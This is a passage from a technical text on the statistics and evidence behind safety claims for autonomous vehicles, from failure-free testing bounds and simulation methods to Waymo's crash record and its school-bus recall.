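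Recent progress has been easier to see in narrow systems with limited world models. Jäger and colleagues (2026), for example, use several backup controllers. The *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead broadens the specification. Most runtime monitors for cars check for collisions or for leaving the road, but a command can pass every collision check and still send the car somewhere from which it cannot complete its journey. This framework checks whether a high-level command would still allow the car to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget.

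## How much failure-free testing can show

A runtime monitor on a driverless car can react only to what the car's perception system detects. Nobody can prove that a perception system recognises pedestrians, so engineers have to run it on examples and count its mistakes. The best possible result is a long test with no mistakes, and a short calculation shows how low a failure rate such a test supports.

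### The basic calculation

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each demand. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes, a tester can reject the failure probability p at 95% confidence if a system that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of such a run:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n must be at least about 3/p. To show that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

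For functions that work continuously, the test is measured in hours instead of trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Raising the confidence to 99% makes the test only about 1.5 times as long, but showing a failure rate ten times lower makes it ten times as long.

A system must be much better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If it fails on one demand in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, it must fail on no more than about one demand in 285,000.

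### When the system fails during the test

One failure does not rule out the claim, but it makes the test longer. With one failure allowed, the condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

where the second term is the chance of exactly one failure. These are the numbers of trials that support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, at 95% confidence:

| Failures in the test | Trials |
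|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

The tester has to choose the number of permitted failures in advance. If the tester plans 30,000 trials but is willing to extend the test to 47,400 after one failure, a system that fails on exactly one demand in 10,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The table also assumes that nobody changes the system, but developers will normally want to fix the fault that caused a failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fix can introduce a new fault and make the system worse by any amount. The only way to gain high confidence in the fix seems to be another long run without failures.

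Reliability growth models can still use the earlier results, because they extrapolate from the times between successive failures. They work reasonably well for modest claims. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. But the total testing behind the estimate rose from 22 times the mean to 71 times. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults causing frequent failures tend to appear first, so later fixes reduce the failure rate by less and less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

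### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft regulators require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once in 10 billion hours on average. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such systems.

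Faster testing can help if the system seldom has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control computer processes ten or more inputs a second, so this doesn't shorten its testing. Checking whether each answer is right can also take longer than running the program.

Another approach is for three teams to write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong at once. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, a rate that about five weeks of testing at one run a second can support. If the versions fail independently, the voting system fails about three times in a trillion runs, or roughly once in 90 million hours. Without independence, its chance of failing in any hour could range from zero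 to about 1%.

Experiments suggest that separately developed versions of a program do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are hard for everybody, so a failure by one team's version makes a failure by another's more likely. Testing also cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that matter. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test will most likely show no joint failure.

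Standards therefore limit what they ask of such tests. Littlewood and Strigini report that UK nuclear guidelines never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 30,000 failure-free trials can support a claim of that rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers should still quantify reliability where they can, because those who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. He shows that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

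### Even odds of another run as long

The chance that a claim is true after a test depends partly on how plausible it was before the test, so a 95% confidence level does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayes' theorem to include this prior belief and directly estimate how long the system will go on working.

Let λ be the unknown failure rate per hour, and suppose the observer starts with no preference for any value of λ over another. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. For a given λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the observer's belief gives

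∫ t₀e^(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

The result is one half when t = t₀, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. A 95% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours would require 19,000 failure-free hours first. If the system fails once during the test, the fraction is squared, and the chance that it then completes an equally long run without failure falls to a quarter.

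Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is rather unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They therefore also work backwards. In their example, a system has passed a 1,000-hour test, and the observer concludes that it has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test began. The test raised that chance by only about four percentage points, so the observer needs some other justification for the 46%, such as a proof.

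### Miles on the road

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies the same statistics to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the 2013 rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

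Comparisons that allow for some failures need many more miles:

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate like human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% safer than human drivers really is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

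In the last row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the car is only 5% safer, detecting the difference in deaths takes 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock add that the death rate for human driving changes over time, and that in the US it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They count deaths, not fatal crashes. Fatal crashes are rarer because one crash can kill several people, so comparing them would take somewhat more miles.

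*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises these estimates and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for the 11 billion miles, in which the car would cause about 99 deaths, but a great deal for much safer cars. For a car that is 90% safer, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 70 million miles, which is too few, because even with no deaths the demonstration would take 275 million. An exact calculation shows that 435 million miles with at most one death would be enough, and a car that is 90% safer would have a 92% chance of passing this test. So a large improvement is far easier to demonstrate than a small one, but still takes hundreds of millions of miles.

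Another objection is that the assumed fleet is too small. In a mailing-list discussion in 2025, Derek Jones called the 400 years that a hundred cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would finish in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock ask whether regulators should allow mass use. Letting 100,000 cars onto the road to find out assumes they should. His reply seems right for a car that needs approval, although the larger fleet is a fair model for monitoring after approval, when road records accumulate quickly.

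In the same discussion, Phil Koopman (2025) argued that people will also judge these cars by things an overall rate leaves out, such as negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another. A car could match the average death rate while killing more pedestrians if it protected its passengers better.

### Frames and encounters

All these calculations rest on the same assumptions:

- The trials are independent of one another.
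- They represent the operational profile, the mix of situations that the system will meet in use.
- The test oracle correctly identifies every failure.
- Neither the system nor its conditions of use change.

Strigini agrees that the constancy assumption is normally false. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because it exposes claims that would be too strong even if every assumption held.

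Each assumption is harder to justify for learned components. Independence fails most obviously with video, because successive images are nearly identical. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 30,000 in 50 minutes. SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system, processes about 40 images of each pedestrian in the last four seconds before a collision, so 30,000 images might show only 750 pedestrians. If the network always succeeds or fails on all 40 images together, the test amounts to 750 trials and supports a failure probability of about one in 250 encounters, not one in 10,000.

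Per-frame accuracy can also make a network sound much more reliable than it is. One error in 10,000 frames means 99.99% accuracy, but at ten frames a second the network makes 3.6 errors an hour. To support a claim of one error in a billion hours, it could make only about one error in 36 trillion frames.

The rate of 3.6 errors an hour also does not determine how dangerous the car is, because isolated misses matter much less than runs of them. One unbroken run of 40 errors every 11 hours would give the same average, and a run that long could make the car fail to detect a pedestrian at all. A safety claim should therefore be based on encounters with pedestrians, and the test needs to include independent encounters.

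### Wrong labels

The labels used as the oracle in a perception test often contain errors. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel et al., 2022) calculates how wrong labels affect the testing of a stop-sign detector. The target is to show with 99.99% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 0.2% of signs without giving a warning. If the labels are perfect, a test on 100,000 stop-sign images must produce fewer than 149 misses.

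Suppose that 0.1% of the labels are wrong. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a missed sign, so the true failure rate could be 0.1 percentage points higher than the measured rate. The limit then drops from 149 misses to 64. If the target were one failure in 10,000, the test would be useless under this worst-case assumption, because wrong labels alone could hide ten times as many failures as the target allows.

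Kläs and colleagues also allow for use outside the detector's intended scope, public roads in Germany, and for monitors that catch some errors. The table shows the highest failure rate that testing may leave possible if the whole argument is to reach 0.2%. Each row adds to the one above:

| Added to the argument | Limit for the test |
|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is out of scope, and the detector always fails there | 0.15% |
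| A monitor catches at least 30% of failures within scope | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning helps detect about half of the out-of-scope use | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The label error and out-of-scope rates are illustrative assumptions. A real safety case would need measured rates, obtained, for example, by checking how often several people agree on a label. Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct when the image misleads everyone, as when a tree almost hides a sign.

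### Drift and retraining

Even a perfect test says little about the future if the mix of situations changes. The total variation distance, d, measures the difference between two operational profiles. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the profiles give to any set of situations. The situations in which the system fails form one such set. If they make up a share p of the test profile, they can therefore make up at most p + d of the profile in use, so

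failure rate in use ≤ p + d.

With p = 0.0001 and d = 0.01, the failure rate in use can reach 0.0101, about a hundred times the tested rate. The detector that fails only on pedestrians with open umbrellas comes close to this limit when it is moved from the dry town to the wet city, where its failure rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. If the two places differ only in how often pedestrians have open umbrellas, d is 0.0099, equal to the increase in the failure rate.

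The bound describes the worst case. The failure rate may not change at all if the new situations are easy, but an engineer who relies on the test alone cannot assume that they are. To keep the bound below 0.0002, the engineer would have to show that d is less than 0.0001. Even if the test missed only one kind of situation, showing that it makes up less than 0.0001 of real use would take about 30,000 independent observations of real use in which it never appears.

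Developers of learned systems also change the systems themselves, often by retraining them on failures they have found. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so a developer cannot easily argue that correcting how the system responds to umbrellas has not changed how it responds to bicycles. On a strict reading, the count of failure-free trials returns to zero after each update. A fleet that needs 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles would have to run the same software throughout for all those miles to count.

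### Estimating the operational profile

Some reliability models for learned components make the operational profile an explicit part of the calculation. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the probability of misclassification per random input as

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx,

where Op(x) describes how likely the image x is in use, and I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 if it does not. This is the probability of failure on demand, adapted to a classifier.

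Nobody can write down Op(x) for every possible image, so Dong and colleagues estimate it from a collected dataset. For each image in it, they also estimate the share of small variations that the network gets wrong. They then combine these local failure rates, giving more weight to regions that are more likely to occur in use.

Three broad groups of images are enough to show how the weighting works:

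| Conditions | Local failure rate | Share of use in town A | Share of use in town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.0001 | 90% | 86% |
| Dusk | 0.001 | 9% | 9% |
| Rain at night | 0.02 | 1% | 5% |

The overall failure rate is about 0.0004 in town A and 0.0012 in town B. If the local rates stay the same, engineers can update the estimate for a new town without repeating the tests.

The small variations have no labels of their own, so the method needs another way to decide which outputs are correct. Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that, in real image datasets, the minimum distance between pictures with different true labels is several times the size of the changes that robustness tests normally use. A slightly altered picture of a pedestrian should therefore keep the label "pedestrian".

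The method cannot give proper weight to situations missing from the dataset. Dong and colleagues mention that the profile could come from the network's training data. If those data contain no umbrellas, the network may never have learned to handle them, and the estimated profile will also treat them as very unlikely. The definition of λ also assumes independent inputs, so consecutive camera frames remain a problem.

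Dong and colleagues cite other researchers who choose test images more efficiently, for example by using signs that the network is likely to misclassify an image. A tester can oversample difficult images and correct for it in the estimate. This can make the estimate more precise when failures occur, but it doesn't shorten a failure-free test. Suppose a tester spends half of 30,000 trials on the 1% of demands that look hardest, and every trial passes. Only 15,000 trials then cover the other 99% of demands, where unexpected failures could still occur. Without further assumptions, the result supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only about one in 5,000, whereas 30,000 trials drawn at random from the operational profile would have supported one in 10,000.

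## What simulation and road records add

Simulators let engineers concentrate on difficult test cases, because a virtual driver can run a red light thousands of times without hurting anyone. Engineers use simulators both to find failures they can fix and to estimate how often failures would occur in real traffic. They can check that estimate against road records, but only once the cars are in service.

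### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing trains an algorithm to make a simulated system fail. Engineers developed it for ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. In a test of a car, the algorithm chooses small disturbances at each time step, such as an error in the measured distance to a pedestrian or a change in the pedestrian's speed. It receives a reward if the run ends in a collision and a penalty for each disturbance, with larger penalties for less likely ones. Over many runs, it learns to produce the most likely collisions it can find.

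Suppose one collision requires a pedestrian to sprint into the road in a way that happens once in a million crossings. Another requires two consecutive, independent sensor errors, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The second collision has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the algorithm ranks it higher. Without the penalty, it might report only absurd collisions, such as one where a pedestrian chases the car.

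The search produces examples of failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. Ten collisions after a day of searching could mean that the car is dangerous or that the algorithm is good at finding collisions. A search that finds none is weak evidence of safety, because a better algorithm might have found some.

### Oversampling dangerous situations

Importance sampling does produce a failure rate. The tester makes dangerous situations more common than they are in real traffic, then gives each result a weight to compensate:

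weight = probability of the situation in real traffic / its probability in the test.

Suppose another driver runs a red light at one in 1,000 of the junctions a car crosses. A tester simulates 10,000 crossings and puts such a driver in half of them:

| Situation | Share of real traffic | Crossings tested | Crashes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs the light | 99.9% | 5,000 | 0 | 1.998 |
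| Another driver runs the light | 0.1% | 5,000 | 100 | 0.002 |

The estimated crash rate is (100 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998)/10,000 = 0.00002, or one crash in 50,000 crossings. With an ordinary mix of traffic, the tester would need about 5 million crossings to see 100 crashes, 500 times the 10,000 used here.

This speed-up depends on the ordinary crossings being safe. A crash in one of them would have made the estimate 11 times as high, because it would count as 1.998 instead of 0.002. The 5,000 ordinary crossings without a crash show, with 95% confidence, only that the car crashes in fewer than about one in 1,700 of them. If the rate were just below that limit, the true overall rate would be about 30 times the estimate. The tester therefore needs another reason to believe ordinary driving is safe, such as a very large number of simulations that each take little computing time.

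### Virtual traffic around a real car

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole traffic scenes and claimed a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives the reduction in test miles as 99.99%, a factor of 10,000. The team removed the long uneventful stretches from driving data and trained virtual drivers on the dangerous moments. These virtual drivers then ran red lights, for example.

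The car under test was real, but all the traffic around it was virtual. It drove on an urban track, Mcity in Ann Arbor, and on a highway track in Ypsilanti. The tests therefore showed how a physical car responds to the virtual drivers, but not whether real drivers behave like them.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, partly checked that second point. In their simulation of Mcity, virtual human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. The mix of crash types was also close to that in Ann Arbor. The team then tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the simulation with more aggressive traffic. After about 3,500 laps and reweighting, they estimated 3,010 crashes per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

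Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, which makes it an easy case for the method. Even a simulation of ordinary traffic would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. A car as safe as a human driver would take 33 million miles to crash that many times, so the speed-up matters much more for such a car.

The laps also exposed faults that nobody had written a test for. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its route and got stuck if another car cut slightly into its path at a particular relative position. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction to yield to a car facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

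### What the simulated rate leaves out

Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the system the exact positions of other road users. The estimate therefore excludes crashes caused by failing to detect them. This is a large omission for a safety case because perception is the part of the system that engineers are least able to cover by proof. Liu and colleagues name realistic sensor data as one of the two main gaps between their simulation and reality.

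The other gap is in how people behave around a driverless car. Matching the human crash rate shows only that the virtual drivers collide with one another about as often as real drivers do. Pedestrians who learn that a driverless car always stops may step out in front of it more readily.

Errors in the assumed traffic also carry over to the result. If drivers run red lights twice as often as the tester in the junction example assumed, the true crash rate from such encounters is twice the estimate. Situations missing from the simulator are a bigger problem, because no weight can correct for something that never occurs in the test. If the traffic lights are broken at one junction in 10,000, the simulator has no broken lights, and the car crashes at half of these junctions, the true crash rate is 0.00007, or 3.5 times the estimate.

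In a separate test of 14 driving skills, Autoware passed only 6, and the results show that findings can depend heavily on which scenarios are tested. Autoware avoided a collision in all 50 cases when a pedestrian used a marked crossing, but collided in 26 of 33 when a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. Testing only marked crossings would have revealed no problem with pedestrians. Liu and colleagues chose the 14 skills to match crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the county, so more than a third of reported crashes were of other types.

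### How well simulated failures match real ones

A simulator that is easier than reality gives false confidence because it fails to expose real failures, while one that is harsher or otherwise wrong raises false alarms, and engineers spend time fixing problems that do not exist. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. It reports that simulated failures may transfer only partially to a physical vehicle, and that different simulators can give different results for the same system.

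Most of the 235 studies tried to reduce the gap, mainly by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both how closely the images matched and whether the car drove the same way. Even those do not necessarily show which differences change a test's verdict. A simulator's visual realism may not indicate whether its verdicts are correct.

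A direct comparison comes from Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran matching tests of lane keeping and obstacle avoidance in four ways:

- entirely in simulation;
- with a real vehicle that received simulated sensor data;
- with a real vehicle whose real sensor data had virtual obstacles added;
- entirely in reality.

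Differences in what the vehicle perceived affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data reproduced real failures best. The vehicle was a small model driving around indoor tracks, so the result may not hold for a full-size car in rain. But it suggests that bypassing perception, as in the Autoware tests, leaves out the part of the system where simulation is least trustworthy.

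*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that engineers at several companies judged a simulator's accuracy by whether it was adequate for a particular purpose. A simulator that is good enough for testing a planner may be useless for testing a camera, because lighting, shadows and sensor effects are hard to reproduce. One engineer added that a network can behave differently after it is converted to run on the car's own computer, a difference that a simulation of the original network would not show.

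Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that a safety case justify confidence in the simulator, including the software that runs it. One practical way to check the simulator is to repeat a sample of the simulated tests on a track, including tests the car passed. Repeating only the failed tests could show where the simulator wrongly predicted a failure, but would miss cases where it wrongly predicted a pass.

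### Neuron coverage

Testers can generate any number of simulated scenes and want to know how thoroughly those scenes exercise a network. For conventional software, they can measure which statements the tests execute. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) found in *Safely Entering the Deep* that this kind of coverage testing, which the automotive standard ISO 26262 requires, does not carry over to neural networks. A typical network performs the same sequence of arithmetic on every image, so a single image can execute nearly all of its code.

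Neuron coverage, which researchers proposed in 2017, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The idea is that a neuron that never activates may hide untested behaviour, much like a line of code that never runs.

However, an active neuron can still contribute to a wrong answer. Consider the two-ReLU network from the proof example, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2) − 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both ReLUs output 1, so this one test activates every neuron, and y is above 0 as required. The same two neurons are active at the known counterexample, x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0, so a tester who stopped at 100% coverage after the first test would have missed the failure.

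Experiments on larger networks have also been discouraging. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) found no strong correlation between the coverage of a set of natural images and the number of images the network got wrong. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated images to raise coverage and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and to images that looked less natural. A safety case should therefore not present high neuron coverage as evidence that few faults remain.

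### Waymo's record against human drivers

Records from real roads avoid the problem of realism because the sensors, weather and other drivers are real. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers. One of these, the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Of those miles, 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

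The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

The table gives the number of crashes expected at the human rate and the number Waymo had, both calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals use the exact Poisson method for Waymo's count but ignore uncertainty in the human benchmark, so they are slightly too narrow.

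| Outcome | Expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by crash type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
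| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a crash type's share grows when its rate falls by less than the total, so rear-end crashes need not have become more frequent. The counts also do not show how many of these crashes began with another driver hitting the back of a Waymo car.

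Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough in these areas to detect a significant difference. Its total is now close to the 275 million miles needed to show that it matches the US death rate of 2013, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths and the system does not change. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but human drivers caused all of the original crashes, so the study cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

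Figures for single cities can be less conclusive than they look. Waymo (2026) reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having no such crashes.

### Is the benchmark fair?

The most useful outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own 82%, but both studies rely on mileage figures and crash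 reports that Waymo supplied.

The results differ more between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because IIHS also counted crashes that damaged only property, but they give very different impressions when read alone.

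The studies also have to allow for human crashes that are never reported to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark accordingly. This is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary by location. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, although human crashes may also be missing from that data.

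Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, many of them in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. It can partly answer the point about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in a 25.3-million-mile insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. How Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver is still unknown, and that comparison is more relevant to a regulator who wants cars to drive like good drivers.

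The similar reduction in airbag deployments also suggests that Waymo does not have fewer injuries just because its cars often travel empty. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including people outside its cars.

Analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026) is harder to answer. The comparison also includes little or no snow and does not adjust for the time of day. It is strong evidence about the streets where Waymo has driven, but an operator who wants to use the cars on icy country roads would need new evidence.

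### The stopped school buses

A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a systematic fault. In the US, drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. Waymo described the cause in a report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

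The cars had long included a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted the movements of other road users. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car moved off. All 3,067 vehicles covered by the recall had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

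Nobody was hit, so the fault added nothing to the crash figures. Even if each of the 12 cited events had injured someone, the reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. The average covers hundreds of millions of miles, so it barely reflects a fault in a rare situation, even one where children may be crossing the road. A safety case therefore needs separate claims about such situations, each with its own evidence.

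Waymo installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and it declined to suspend service in school districts. But Koopman says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem. Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reports that the local school district has recorded more than 20 violations and that federal investigators are examining another from 25 March 2026.

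At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account and adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo could therefore be right that its cars do better than human drivers, but only because many human drivers do badly. The incident also shows that testing the driving software alone would leave out the remote staff, on whom the system partly depends.

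### What a software update does to earlier miles

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company pools them because splitting them would make the comparisons less precise, and it points out that recent miles make up a growing share. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but the total is much weaker evidence about the next version. The school-bus fault, for example, first appeared with the August 2025 release, so miles driven with earlier software could not have revealed it.

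To use the earlier miles in a safety case, engineers have to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose they are 95% sure that the old version meets a claim and 90% sure that the update has not made it worse. They can then be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the claim, because the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%. A second update with the same uncertainty lowers this minimum to 75%, and after ten updates it is zero. If they are 99% sure about each update, the minimum after ten is still 85%.

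One way to justify such confidence is to show that the change cannot affect the behaviour in question. This may work for a small change to conventional code, but it is much harder for a change to prediction, which influences almost everything the car does. The school-bus fault arose because a change in one part of the software affected a feature that had previously caused no such problem.

Engineers can also use recorded encounters from earlier driving as test cases for both versions. This works well as long as both versions behave alike. If the new version brakes earlier, a recorded cyclist will not react, so the engineers need a simulator to predict what the cyclist would have done. They also need a test oracle that detects more than collisions. Otherwise, a replay of the school-bus encounters would have counted every illegal pass as a success.

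A third argument uses the record as evidence about the company's procedure for approving releases. Waymo describes its crash data as a check on that procedure. The relevant sample size is the number of releases, not the number of miles. If releases count as independent trials, 20 good ones in a row would still be consistent with a chance of up to about 14% that the next one is bad. The August 2025 release, which reached the whole fleet with the school-bus fault, counts against the procedure.

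The remaining option is to gather new evidence quickly, starting with a few cars, as Waymo did when it introduced the fix in stages. Its fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week. Over the distance the fleet covers in eleven weeks, human drivers would have about nine crashes with serious or fatal injuries. If the new version had none, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the version's crash rate was below about a third of the human rate. But by then the public would have been exposed to the new version for eleven weeks. In 2025, Waymo began replacing the faulty version eleven weeks after releasing it.

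## Process evidence and expert judgement

Process evidence, such as a company's procedure for approving software releases, supports a safety claim only through a chain of reasoning:

- The developers followed a certain method and were competent to use it.
- People who use this method make fewer faults or catch more of them.
- A system with fewer faults is safer in use.

An assessor can check from records whether developers followed a method, but only research can show whether the method reduces faults. Reducing faults also may not make a system much safer, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In the data on large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, removing the third of the faults that cause errors least often would barely change the failure rate.

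### The record of software standards

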